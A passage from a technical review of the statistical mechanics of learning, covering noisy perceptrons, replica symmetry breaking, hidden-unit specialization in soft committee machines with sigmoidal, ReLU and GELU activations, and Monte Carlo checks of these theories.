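ε_t = ½σ²(1−1/α) + T/(2α).

With σ² = 1 and five examples per weight, the two theories compare as follows.

| T | D, both theories | Exact ε_t | Annealed ε_t |
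|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.410 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 1.400 | 1.364 |

At T = 0 the annealed theory predicts that the student fits 5N noisy labels perfectly with N weights, which is impossible. Without noise, both formulas reduce to T/(2α). The annealed theory gets D right only by coincidence in this model, and its incorrect training error shows that the approximation fails.

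### Jumps that vanish and tails that slow down

Sporre's ±1 perceptron with a larger teacher shows how noise affects the learning curve. Without noise, ε_g is so steep near R = 1 that the perfect student is a minimum of the free energy at every load. Noise removes this minimum because arccos(γR) has a finite slope at R = 1. If the noise is weak, a second minimum still appears close to R = 1 at some load. At a higher load it becomes the deeper one and the error drops abruptly, though not all the way to ε_min. With stronger noise, the two minima merge and the curve is smooth.

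In the high-temperature limit, the boundary between learning curves with a jump and those without is at γ = 0.965, where the teacher has 7 per cent more inputs than the student. With one step of replica symmetry breaking, Sporre finds the boundary at γ = 0.995, or 1 per cent more inputs. Between these values, the high-temperature limit predicts a jump that does not occur at low temperature. At γ = 0.99, the replica-symmetric curves have no jump at low temperature but develop one as the temperature rises.

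| Extra teacher inputs | ε_min | Better state appears at α | Jump at α | Poor state ends at α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.69 |
| 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The loads in the table come from Sporre's one-step solution. In the noiseless case, that solution puts the end of the poor state at a load of 1.67, which corrects the value of 1.63 that Seung and colleagues gave.

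The tail changes more than the jump. In the high-temperature limit, the condition for a minimum is

aγ/(π√(1−γ²R²)) = artanh R,

and for large a the excess error ε_g − ε_min falls exponentially, because artanh R grows only as the logarithm of 1/(1−R). The annealed approximation also gives an exponential. The replica-symmetric theory gives ln α/α at temperatures above zero, and one step of symmetry breaking gives (ln α/α)². Sporre notes that an independently derived upper bound for the same perceptron falls as (ln α/α)² too, which speaks for the one-step result.

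A rough count of errors shows where the power law comes from. On αN examples, students whose overlap with the best student is 1−η, with η small, make on average about αNη more errors than the best student. But they disagree with it on about αN√η examples, because the angle between the weight vectors grows as √η. Chance determines which student is right in many of these disagreements, so the difference in training errors varies by about √(αN√η) from student to student. Among e^(Ns) students, the luckiest beats the average by about √(Ns) times this variation.

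With ±1 weights, s is about ½η ln(1/η). Gain and loss balance at √η ∝ ln(1/η)/α, so η and the excess error both fall as (ln α/α)². Both shortcuts leave out the scatter, so they include only the loss.

With continuous weights, s is of order one apart from logarithms, and the same balance gives an excess error of α^(−2/3). Uezu and Kabashima found that the exponent changes in this case. For a student that minimizes training errors, the replica-symmetric equations give α^(−1/2), while one step of symmetry breaking gives α^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic correction. With the second exponent, ten times as many examples reduce the excess error by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 3.2.

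Whether a ±1 student can still find the best weights exactly depends on the noise near the dividing plane. Uezu (2001), in *On the conditions for the existence of Perfect Learning and power law*, describes this noise by an exponent δ. At a small distance u from the plane, the probability of the correct label exceeds ½ by an amount proportional to |u|^δ. Output noise has δ = 0 and input noise has δ = 1. The excess error near the best student is proportional to η^((1+δ)/2). The shortcuts compare only the average energy with the entropy, and they predict perfect learning at a finite load for every δ below 1. Including fluctuations in the energy lowers this limit to ½. Both calculations therefore give perfect learning for output noise and rule it out for input noise, but the shortcuts wrongly predict it for δ between ½ and 1.

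### When a warmer student generalizes better

When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, both shortcuts predict that training noise never lowers the error. In the high-temperature limit, lowering the temperature T raises a = α/T, which lowers the error. In the annealed approximation, the examples pull the student towards the teacher more strongly at lower temperature (larger β), whatever the overlap between the two. In 1989, *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* studied how thermal noise improves generalization. Deriving this effect requires the replica method.

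Schottky and Krey calculated the best student temperature for a perceptron with continuous weights and output noise. They also describe the teacher's noise by a temperature, which they set to 1, making 27 per cent of the labels wrong. With five examples per weight, the best student temperature is about 0.35, and for very large training sets it tends to 0.605. They find that noise in the student begins to help at about 0.6 examples per weight, although their curve for one example per weight (α = 1) shows no maximum, so any benefit there must be very small.

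The best temperature for a single Gibbs student is below the teacher's because the student's own randomness also adds to its error. Averaging the weights of all students removes that randomness, and the averaged student does best when the students' temperature equals the teacher's. Its error changes very little near that temperature.

Schottky and Krey sampled students at random for a perceptron with 10 inputs and 20 training examples, 5 of them with flipped labels, to see why errors on the training set can help. In one run, 215 students fitted all 20 labels and so disagreed with the true rule on 5. Of the students with exactly one training error, 1746 missed a flipped label, which brought them closer to the rule, and 1146 missed a correct one. That is an average of about 349 students per flipped label and 76 per correct label. Flipped labels conflict with the rest of the training set, so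 allowing an error on one makes much more of the weight space available. In this small system, more noise helped up to a student temperature of about 0.4.

Assuming replica symmetry can exaggerate the benefit. An earlier replica-symmetric calculation by Géza Györgyi for a similar model predicted a large gain from a little noise. Schottky and Krey found that at α = 5 replica symmetry fails below a student temperature of about 0.27. With one step of symmetry breaking, the cold student is almost as good as the student at the best temperature, so Györgyi's calculation had overestimated the cold student's error. The benefit itself is real, since the best temperature is also above zero at α = 2, where a student can still fit the whole noisy training set and replica symmetry holds at every temperature.

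### Genuine spin-glass phases

The version space of a perceptron with continuous weights is connected, but once the labels contain too many contradictions, no student fits every example. Each smallest possible set of errors then has its own region of weight space, and Schottky and Krey point out that students between two such regions make more errors than those inside. The regions are separate clusters at low temperature, but at higher temperature the students between them become probable enough to join them, and replica symmetry returns.

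The spin-glass state that Sompolinsky and colleagues found for a realizable rule was only metastable, because the perfect student had a lower free energy. An unrealizable rule has no perfect student, so the spin-glass state can be the equilibrium state. In that case, more time doesn't help a student leave it, whereas in principle it would if the state were metastable.

Weights of ±1 freeze more easily than continuous ones. For labels flipped with probability ¼ and five examples per weight, Uezu gives a critical temperature of about 0.7. Schottky and Krey found 0.27 for continuous weights at a similar noise level. Uezu also finds that with input noise, the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero at a finite number of examples per weight, whatever the temperature, so enough data always freezes the student.

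For ±1 weights, Sporre's calculation of the frozen state takes little more work than the replica-symmetric one. Each cluster is a single student, so the one-step solution consists of the replica-symmetric states with zero entropy. At a given load, one lowers the temperature until the entropy reaches zero. The overlap R at that point holds for all lower temperatures, and further cooling changes neither the training error nor the generalization error.

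This describes students drawn from the Gibbs distribution, but a training algorithm may reach other parts of weight space. For ±1 weights and random labels, Mézard notes that exponentially rare regions contain many neighbouring solutions and are easy to find.

### Warning signs in a calculation

The training error is the easiest thing to check. If labels are wrong with probability p and the training set is very large, no student can get below a training error of p. The annealed formula can fall below this limit. At p = 0.27, it gives even a student with the teacher's exact weights a training error of 12 per cent at β = 1 and zero at T = 0. For squared errors and a linear student, the corresponding limit is ½σ²(1−1/α).

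Replica-symmetric theories can fail a similar check. Above some load, a student at zero temperature should be unable to fit a noisy training set. For a committee machine, a two-layer network whose hidden perceptrons vote on the output, Sporre found no such load in the replica-symmetric equations and concluded that the approximation was bad.

With discrete weights, negative entropy is a sign of an error. Uezu found that as the load grows, the entropy becomes negative before the stability test fails, for every kind of noise in the calculation. With continuous weights, the entropy is the logarithm of a volume and can be negative without any error, so the stability test is the main check.

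Simulations can also reveal the problem. If a student with right-or-wrong errors generalizes best at a temperature above zero, both shortcuts are unsuitable because neither can reproduce such an optimum. The replica-symmetric curve then needs a stability test below the optimal temperature, where it may overestimate the error. Meir and Fontanari (1992), in *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, suggest tracking the training and generalization errors as the training set grows. For discrete weights, they found three qualitatively different patterns, depending on the student's architecture and the source of the examples, and proposed using them to judge whether an architecture suits its task.

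The absence of an optimum at nonzero temperature proves little. A linear student with noisy labels has a weight error of (σ²+T)/(α−1), so it does best at zero temperature however noisy the labels are.

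## Networks with a hidden layer: when units specialize

A perceptron has one weight vector, and learning a rule means turning that vector towards the teacher's. A network with a hidden layer has several, and each of the student's hidden units must learn to imitate a different unit of the teacher. With few examples, all the student's units learn the same blend of the teacher's units. Above a critical number of examples, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit, which physicists call specialization. Whether specialization starts gradually or with a jump depends mainly on the activation function, which a hidden unit applies to its weighted sum.

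### The soft committee machine

The standard model for this is the soft committee machine. Hidden unit k forms the weighted sum x_k = w_k·ξ/√N and applies the activation function g, and the network outputs

σ = [g(x₁) + … + g(x_K)] / √K.

Only the KN weights between the inputs and the hidden units are adjustable. The committee machine is called "soft" because its hidden units have graded outputs, whereas those of an ordinary committee machine take only two values. The teacher has the same form, with K weight vectors at right angles to one another. All weight vectors of both student and teacher have length √N. Biehl and colleagues point out that fixing the lengths gives the student considerable advance knowledge, because the output depends on them. The error on an example is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs.

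The rule is realizable by more than one student. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so with K = 5 hidden units there are 5! = 120 perfect students. A student that specializes must approach one of them.

### From KN weights to three overlaps

The generalization error depends on the overlaps between all pairs of weight vectors. There are K² overlaps between student and teacher units and K(K−1)/2 among the student's own units, or 35 in all for K = 5. Biehl and colleagues reduce them to three by assuming site symmetry, meaning that all hidden units are in the same situation:

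- R is the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit.
- S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units.
- C is the overlap between two different student units.

An unspecialized student has R = S, and the perfect student has R = 1 and S = C = 0.

Let G(ρ) be the average of g(x)g(y) for two Gaussian variables with mean zero, variance one and correlation ρ. Multiplying out the squared difference between the outputs gives

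ε_g = G(1) − G(R) + ((K−1)/2) [G(C) + G(0) − 2G(S)].

The first two terms measure how well each student unit matches its own teacher unit, and the bracket contains the contributions from all pairs of different units. The activation function enters only through G.

The entropy is again half the logarithm of the determinant of the overlap matrix. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, give a short argument for this. A linear transformation turns vectors at right angles into vectors with any desired overlaps, and for large N it changes the available volume by the determinant to the power N/2. Under site symmetry, the determinant has one factor for the sum of the student's weight vectors and K−1 equal factors for their differences:

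s = ½ ln[1 + (K−1)C − (R+(K−1)S)²] + ((K−1)/2) ln[1 − C − (R−S)²].

With the scaled load a = βP/(KN), the free energy in the high-temperature limit is

βf = aKε_g − s.

The factor K appears because P is now aKN/β. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the perceptron, except that the minimum is over three overlaps instead of one.

Assuming site symmetry excludes states in which only some student units have specialized or two student units share a teacher unit. Oostwal and colleagues checked that their minima remain stable when all the overlaps can vary separately. This check covers only small changes, and Oostwal and colleagues expect partially specialized states in large networks. The assumption is also valid only if all hidden units count equally in the output. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), the output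 weights differ, and the unit with the largest output weight specializes first.

### Sigmoidal units: a jump and a persistent trap

Biehl and colleagues used g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. It gives G(ρ) = (2/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

With two hidden units the transition is continuous, so the learning curve has a kink at this point but no jump. R and S are equal up to a ≈ 23.7, and beyond that their difference grows as the square root of a − 23.7. With three or more hidden units the transition is first-order. For K = 5 the stages are as follows.

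| Scaled load a | What happens |
|---|---|
| below 44.3 | The unspecialized state is the only minimum. |
| 44.3 | A specialized state with a much lower error appears as a local minimum. |
| 46.6 | The specialized state becomes the global minimum, and the typical error jumps. |
| 62.8 | The unspecialized minimum disappears. |

When K = 2, exchanging the two student units swaps R and S, so the free energy stays the same when R − S changes sign. With three or more units, no exchange of units swaps R and S.

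Oostwal and colleagues found that beyond 62.8 a state with R < S replaces the unspecialized state. In it, each student unit resembles one teacher unit less than the others. This corrected the 1998 paper by Biehl and colleagues, which had the poor state ending at 62.8. The new state branches off smoothly from the unspecialized one and also generalizes poorly. It remains a local minimum however large the training set is, so more data alone does not bring a student that starts out unspecialized to the specialized state.

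For very large K (but still much smaller than N), the calculation reduces to a single variable, Δ = R − S. The examples then force the sum of the student's weight vectors to match the sum of the teacher's almost exactly, which gives C = 0 and S = (1−Δ)/K to leading order. The free energy per hidden unit becomes

βf/K = a ε_g(Δ) − ½ ln(1−Δ²), with

ε_g(Δ) = G(1) − G(Δ) − G′(0)(1−Δ).

At Δ = 0, where the student is unspecialized, the error is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015. This is less than 5 per cent of the error of a student with random weights, which is 1/3. The unspecialized student reaches this low error by reproducing the linear part of the teacher's output, which depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Learning that sum takes of order N/β examples instead of KN/β. At P = 31N/β the error is 0.031.

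The remaining 0.015 comes from the curvature of the activation function, and only specialization can reduce it. The specialized state appears at a ≈ 61.0 and becomes the global minimum at a ≈ 69.1. There Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.75, and the error falls from 0.0150 to 0.0089.

The unspecialized minimum persists up to a much larger a, 4πK. For small Δ, specialization lowers the entropy by ½Δ², while it lowers the energy only by a term of order Δ³ when K is infinite. At finite K, an unspecialized unit has an overlap of 1/K with each teacher unit, where the second derivative of G is about 1/(4πK). This lowers the energy term by a further aΔ²/(8πK), which exceeds the entropy loss when a is larger than 4πK. For K = 5 the formula gives 62.8, the same as the full calculation.

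Without site symmetry, the free energy in this limit is a sum with one such term for each hidden unit, so the units can specialize one at a time. But the barrier is high even for a single unit. At a = 69.1 with 1000 inputs, the least likely state a unit passes through as it specializes is about 10¹² times less likely than the unspecialized state.

### Rectified linear units: a gradual start

Most deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output g(x) = max(0, x). For them

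G(ρ) = ρ/4 + [√(1−ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ] / (2π).

Oostwal and colleagues found a continuous transition for every K, at a ≈ 6.1 for two hidden units and 6.2 for ten. For K → ∞ the error is

ε_g(Δ) = 1/4 − [√(1−Δ²) + Δ arcsin Δ] / (2π),

and the free energy has its minimum where

a = 2πΔ / [(1−Δ²) arcsin Δ].

As Δ goes to zero, the right side tends to 2π, so specialization begins at a = 2π ≈ 6.28, without a jump. Below this value, the error stays at 0.091, compared with 0.341 for a random student. Above it, Δ grows as the square root of a − 2π, and the error at first falls linearly. The error is 0.070 at a = 8, 0.050 at a ≈ 11 and 0.020 at a ≈ 27.

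Both formulas stay the same if Δ changes sign. So there are two branches beyond the transition, one with R > S and one with R < S, and for K → ∞ they have the same error. In the second branch, R tends to −1 as the training set grows, so each student unit ends up pointing opposite to its teacher unit, but the network still generalizes perfectly.

Oostwal and colleagues explain this with the identity

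max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x).

A student unit that points exactly away from its teacher unit outputs max(0, −x*), where x* is the teacher unit's weighted sum. Adding the linear function x* gives the teacher unit's output, max(0, x*), and the other K−1 student units can supply this term together. A student unit with a small overlap S with the teacher unit outputs on average a constant plus Sx*/2, so an overlap of 2/(K−1) for each of the others is enough. All K student units can do this for one another at the same time.

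At finite K this works only approximately. For K = 10, reversing each teacher vector and adding one fifth of the sum of all ten gives such a student. The new vectors have the right length and are still at right angles to one another, with R = −0.8 and S = 0.2. The student's error is about 0.008, so being trapped in the wrong branch does little harm to a ReLU student. This construction fails with sigmoidal units. A reversed unit outputs −g(x*), so the others would have to supply 2g(x*), including its curvature, but their combined response is only linear.

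Oostwal and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks should be easier to train than sigmoidal ones. They base this on the type of transition and the quality of the competing states rather than on the critical loads. The critical loads are not comparable because multiplying an activation function by a constant changes its critical load without changing anything essential about the network.

### What decides between a jump and a gradual start

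One possible explanation for the difference is that ReLU is convex and a sigmoid is not. Richert, Straat and colleagues, in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*, ruled this out with the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU),

g(x) = (x/2) [1 + erf(γx/√2)].

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that dips below zero for negative x, so it is not convex. Its transition is nevertheless continuous for every K and every slope parameter γ. When GELU was mixed with the sigmoidal function, even a small share of the sigmoid made the transition discontinuous.

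For large K, one can understand both results from the series

G(ρ) = G₀ + G₁ρ + G₂ρ² + G₃ρ³ + …,

whose coefficients are never negative. When Δ is small, the free energy per hidden unit is, apart from a constant,

(½ − aG₂)Δ² − aG₃Δ³ + terms of fourth order.

G₁ drops out because an unspecialized student already reproduces the linear part. If G₃ is zero and the fourth-order term is positive, specialization starts continuously at a = 1/(2G₂). If G₃ is positive, the cubic term favours positive Δ, and a specialized state takes over discontinuously while the unspecialized state is still stable. If G₂ is zero, the unspecialized state is stable at every a, so specialization can only occur discontinuously.

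ReLU and GELU are each the sum of a linear function and an even function, so their G₃ is zero. For ReLU, G₂ = 1/(4π) gives the critical load of 2π. The sigmoid is an odd function, so its G₂ is zero and its G₃ is positive. A mixture of GELU and sigmoid has nonzero G₂ and G₃. For this mixture, the expansion reproduces the formula Richert and colleagues derived, in which the transition is continuous only if the sigmoid's share is zero.

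| Activation function | Hidden units | Transition | Critical a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | continuous | 23.7 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | jump | 46.6 |
| Sigmoid | K → ∞ | jump | 69.1 |
| ReLU | 2 | continuous | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | continuous | 6.2 |
| ReLU | K → ∞ | continuous | 6.28 |
| GELU, γ = 1 | K → ∞ | continuous | 5.58 |
| GELU, γ = √2 | K → ∞ | continuous | 5.30 |

As γ → 0, GELU becomes linear and its critical load goes to infinity. A linear network never specializes because its output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors.

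The coefficients of G come from expanding the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian variables. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, used this expansion to extend the theory of gradient descent in soft committee machines to arbitrary activation functions. The same three types of behaviour occur in much wider networks. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* compares three activation functions and finds no transition for one, a continuous transition for another and a sharp transition for the third.

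### The tail: half a T per weight

Once the units have specialized, the activation function hardly matters for the rest of the learning curve. Close to the perfect student, the energy is a quadratic function of the deviations in the weights. Under a Gibbs distribution, each direction in which the energy grows quadratically has an average energy of T/2, however steep the growth. The KN weights together therefore have an energy of KNT/2. At high temperature this energy equals P ε_g, so

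ε_g = KNT/(2P) = 1/(2a).

This holds for both sigmoidal and ReLU units and for any number of hidden units. The perceptron with a sign output and continuous weights has a tail of 1/a, twice as large, because its error grows in proportion to the distance from the teacher rather than the distance squared.

The tail is 1/(2a). The 1998 preprint by Biehl and colleagues mistakenly gives it as 2/a, but the preprint's own equation for Δ at large K gives 1 − Δ = π√3/[2(2−√3)a] near the teacher, and substituting this into the error formula gives 1/(2a). Oostwal and colleagues also report 1/(2a) for a single hidden unit.

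### Sigmoidal units at lower temperatures

Ahr and colleagues tested these results with a replica calculation for sigmoidal units at any temperature, in the limit of large K. They assumed replica symmetry and site symmetry. The calculation confirms the first-order transition, and the unspecialized state is again locally stable at every load, with the same error of 1/3 − 1/π. In the specialized state, lowering the temperature always reduces the error.

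At zero temperature, the student goes from poor to perfect generalization at α = 1, where the number of examples equals the number of weights. Each example gives the exact value of a smooth function of the weights, so KN examples provide KN equations for KN unknowns. The jump of the ±1 perceptron has a different cause, the discreteness of its weights. The high-temperature theory cannot produce a jump to perfect generalization here, because its specialized student always has a thermal error of about 1/(2a).

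The replica calculation also shows a second transition, within the unspecialized state. Two students trained on the same examples begin to resemble each other unit by unit, although neither is any closer to the individual units of the teacher. The generalization error does not change, but the training error jumps to a slightly higher value. This happens at about 6.18 examples per weight for β = 100, 139 for β = 10 and 489 for β = 5, which correspond to a = βα = 618, 1390 and 2445. These values of a increase with temperature, which explains why the transition does not appear in the high-temperature limit. Ahr and colleagues suspect that replica symmetry may fail here, because in committee machines with yes/no units, symmetry breaking moves the corresponding transition to a lower load and makes it continuous.

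### ReLU at lower temperatures

For ReLU, the critical load from the 2026 replica calculation by Afanah and Rosenow is

α_c = 2π/β + (π−2)/2

examples per weight. The first term is the high-temperature result. The second is 2π times 0.091, the error of the unspecialized student. The annealed approximation gives a correction twice as large, π − 2, for the load at which the unspecialized state becomes unstable.

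| β | High-temperature limit | Replica | Annealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 6.28 | 6.85 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 1.77 |
| ∞ (T = 0) | 0 | 0.57 | 1.14 |

The high-temperature limit is never off by more than 0.57 examples per weight. But at β = 10 the true value is almost twice the high-temperature value, and at zero temperature the high-temperature value falls to zero, so the correction makes up the entire true value.

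Although specialization starts continuously at every temperature, the whole learning curve need not be continuous. At zero temperature, two students resemble each other exactly as much as each resembles the teacher, as the Nishimori condition requires, and their equations reduce to

α = 2πΔ ε_g(Δ) / [(1−Δ) arcsin Δ].

According to this equation, the error falls smoothly from 0.091 at α = 0.57 to about 0.03 at α = 1. Above α = 1, the perfect student has the lower free energy, so the error drops to zero, as it does for sigmoidal units. The imperfect state remains metastable up to α ≈ 1.03. The high-temperature limit shows the gradual start of this zero-temperature ReLU curve but not the sudden drop at its end.

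All of these results assume replica symmetry, and Afanah and Rosenow did not test its stability. They also assumed site symmetry, which excludes solutions where units specialize one after another.

### When the weights can change length

Practitioners rarely fix the lengths of the weight vectors in advance. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, dropped this restriction and added weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Their replica theory applies to general activation and loss functions, for networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. They assume replica symmetry and equal roles for all hidden units.

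They find three kinds of solution. The student is unspecialized in the first and specialized in the second. In the third, which they call memorization, different students trained on the same data resemble each other unit by unit but not the teacher. Ahr and colleagues had already found such a state for weights of fixed length.

For sigmoidal units, the transition to specialization is discontinuous at every temperature studied. The student jumps to the specialized state from the unspecialized state at β = 10 and from the memorizing state at zero temperature. For ReLU units, the transition is continuous at β = 10, as the high-temperature theory predicts, but discontinuous at very large β.

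The ReLU result need not contradict Afanah and Rosenow's, because the two calculations describe different students at low temperature. Afanah and Rosenow draw a student at random from all those that fit the data and have the teacher's weight lengths. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let β go to infinity at a fixed λ, which selects the students with the lowest penalized training error. In the fixed-length calculation at zero temperature, the unspecialized state becomes unstable towards both specialization and memorization at the same load, 0.57, so changing how the student is chosen can easily determine which comes first.

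Pérez Ortiz and colleagues checked the theory with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. They used 10 hidden units, 500 inputs and a single training set for each load. At β = 10, the measured errors and overlaps agree well with the theory, although the theory assumes a large hidden layer. With sigmoidal units, runs that start close to the teacher follow the specialized solution as soon as it exists, but runs that start from random weights stay in the poor state well beyond the predicted transition.

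The check is weaker at β = 10,000. Some runs that began near the teacher had an error below the lowest average error that any method can achieve. These runs had probably not reached equilibrium, so their starting point still lowered their error.

The theory also gives the optimal strength of weight decay. In a calculation for sigmoidal units at zero temperature with slightly noisy labels, strong decay is better when data are scarce because it keeps the student unspecialized, while weak decay lets the student memorize the examples and generalize less well. Once there are enough examples for specialization, weaker decay is better. The optimal strength changes abruptly as the training set grows.

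### Wider students and wider teachers

The calculations so far assume that the student and teacher have the same number of hidden units, and that there are far more inputs than hidden units. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) relaxes both assumptions for ReLU in the high-temperature limit. It replaces the individual overlaps with three sums over all units, because in a very wide network the overlaps outnumber the weights.

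As long as the teacher's M hidden units are few compared with the inputs, the transition stays close to a = 2π, whether the student has fewer units than the teacher or many more. The width of the student mainly affects the error before the transition, which in their formula is about

0.045 (1 + M/K).

An unspecialized student half as wide as the teacher has an error of 0.136, one of equal width 0.091, and a very wide one 0.045. This error has two parts. The first comes from the nonlinear part of the teacher's output, which an unspecialized student cannot reproduce. The second comes from the nonlinear parts of the student's units, which act as noise and average out when there are many units. The expansion is accurate up to the specialization transition and shortly after it, but not deep in the specialized state.

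The sharp transition disappears if the teacher's width is a sizable fraction of the number of inputs. When the student and teacher are equally wide, with a width of a tenth or a half of the number of inputs, the error decreases smoothly as the training set grows.

For other activation functions, a transition can exist even at such widths. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) considers a student that knows the correct distribution of the teacher's weights. Below a critical load, the free energy is practically the same for every distribution of the teacher's weights, so a theory that assumes Gaussian weights describes it well. Above that load, the student specializes and the distribution matters. With a quadratic activation function, the transition exists only if the weights are discrete. The output of such a network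 is a sum of squares, which stays the same when the hidden units' weight vectors rotate among themselves, so the data do not single out individual units. Activation functions with terms beyond the quadratic lack this symmetry, and the paper predicts a transition for them even with Gaussian weights.

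## Checking the theory by Monte Carlo simulation

The calculations so far assume very many inputs, and most of them also assume replica symmetry or site symmetry. A Monte Carlo simulation needs none of these assumptions. It draws a training set, samples student weights from the Gibbs distribution for that set, and measures their errors. This tests the calculations, but not whether real training leads to a Gibbs distribution, because the sampler is designed to produce one.

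### The Metropolis procedure

The standard sampler is the Metropolis algorithm. It proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one according to its effect on the summed training error E.

1. Choose N, the load and β. Draw the teacher's weights at random (±1, or Gaussian numbers rescaled to length √N), draw P random inputs and let the teacher label them.
2. Choose starting weights for the student and calculate E.
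3. Propose a change. For ±1 weights, flip one randomly chosen weight. For continuous weights, add independent Gaussian noise of size s to every weight and rescale each weight vector to length √N.
4. Calculate the resulting change in energy, ΔE. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(−βΔE)), and otherwise keep the old ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the errors and overlaps stop drifting. For continuous weights, adjust s during this phase until the sampler accepts about half of its proposals, then leave s fixed.
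6. Continue, and record the overlaps, ε_t = E/P and ε_g at regular intervals. After a rejection, the old weights count again.
7. Repeat everything with new teachers and training sets, and average the results.

This works because the acceptance rule leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged once the student has reached it. In that distribution, if two weight settings differ in energy by ΔE, the one with the higher energy is less probable by a factor exp(−βΔE). The sampler accepts every proposed move down in energy, but accepts the reverse move only with probability exp(−βΔE), so moves in the two directions are equally frequent. This balance requires the sampler to propose each move with the same probability as its reverse. Single flips meet this condition. So does Gaussian noise followed by rescaling, because the chance of proposing a new direction depends only on its angle to the old one.

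The energy in step 4 is the sum of the errors. A program that uses the mean error instead runs at a temperature P times too high. No test set is needed, because the teacher is known and ε_g can be computed from the overlaps. For ±1 weights, storing the student's weighted sum for each example saves time. Flipping a weight changes each sum by a known amount, so updating all of them takes P operations instead of the PN needed to recompute them.

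The sampler accepts nearly all very small steps, but they barely move the student, and it rejects nearly all large ones. Near a minimum of the energy, it accepts half of its proposals if a random step raises E by about 0.9T on average. For a ReLU student with 200 weights, 24 examples per weight and β = 1, this gives a step size of s ≈ 0.03, compared with a typical weight of size 1. The student's weights then take roughly 1000 steps to lose their correlation with their earlier values.

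Langevin dynamics samples the same distribution if the variance of the noise is 2T per unit of time. Oostwal and colleagues give the variance as 2β. They ran their simulations at β = 1, where the two values agree, and used the Metropolis method rather than Langevin dynamics.

### Tests with a known answer

Before comparing a Monte Carlo sampler with an approximate theory, one can test it on cases with exact answers. With 15 weights of ±1 there are only 32,768 possible students, so a computer can list them all and calculate any Gibbs average exactly for a given training set. The sampler must reproduce these averages within its statistical error.

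Another exact test works for any N and P. If the teacher is drawn from the distribution that the student's weights have at β = 0, and each label is flipped with probability 1/(1+e^β), the Nishimori condition holds. The teacher and student then disagree with the same number of training labels on average, so the student's training error, averaged over training sets, must equal the flip rate. For squared errors, the labels instead get Gaussian noise of variance T, and the average error per training example must be T/2.

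In this matched setting, a student that starts with the teacher's weights already has the right average training error, so any systematic drift in that average means there is a programming mistake. The overlap R still has to relax from 1 down to q, the overlap between two students.

### Has the student reached equilibrium?

A curve that has stopped drifting may belong to a metastable state. The usual check is to run the simulation on the same training set from two very different starting points, random weights and the teacher's weights. The generalization error falls towards its equilibrium value in the first run and rises towards it in the second. If the two runs don't meet, at least one has not reached equilibrium. The runs by Pérez Ortiz and colleagues at β = 10,000 did not meet.

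Oostwal and colleagues found that below the specialization transition, their networks reached the same unspecialized state from every start. Above it, a finite network would eventually visit all competing states, but this can take extremely long. Rather than wait for equilibrium, they measured each state separately, using starting weights that slightly favoured it. They call the results quasi-stationary. This method shows which states a student can stay in for a while, but not which state has the lower free energy.

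The scatter between independent training sets is the right basis for error bars. Successive measurements in one run share a training set and are strongly correlated, so their scatter is a poor measure of how much the result would change with new examples.

### How a first-order transition appears

The perceptron with ±1 weights is the simplest model in which to look for the hysteresis that Kinzel described. One simulation adds examples in small batches to the training set of a student with random initial weights, letting the student adjust after each batch. A second simulation removes examples from the training set of a student that starts with the teacher's weights. If the transition is first-order, the two learning curves differ over a range of loads. Biehl reports that Monte Carlo simulations of training have shown this kind of hysteresis.

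The width of the loop depends on the speed of the experiment and on N. The time to cross the barrier of 0.054 per weight at a = 1.7 grows roughly as exp(0.054N):

| Number of weights N | exp(0.054N) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 15 |
| 100 | 220 |
| 200 | 49,000 |
| 1000 | 3 × 10²³ |

With 50 weights, the student can switch between the two states many times in one run, so a histogram of ε_g over a long run has two peaks, one at zero and one near 0.30. With 1000 weights, the student never switches, and a run only shows the state it started in. A simulation therefore needs small networks to show both states in equilibrium and large ones to show trapping. The transition is first-order if the dip between the peaks deepens as N grows, but not if the peaks merge.

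The histogram should show the error, not individual overlaps. In a committee machine, a specialized student has some large overlaps with the teacher's units and some small ones, so a histogram of all the overlaps has two peaks even when specialization began continuously.

Hysteresis only brackets the critical load. To locate it, we can measure the free energy of the poor state without ever crossing the barrier. For ±1 weights and a fixed training set,

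ln Z = N ln 2 − ∫₀^β ⟨E⟩ dβ′,

where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy at inverse temperature β′. One raises β′ from zero in small steps, lets the student settle each time, and adds up the measured energies. The perfect student contributes ln 1 = 0, so it takes over when the integral reaches N ln 2. In the high-temperature limit, this becomes a statement about the learning curve itself: the area under the poor branch, from a = 0 to the jump at 1.69, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

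### What the perceptron simulations established

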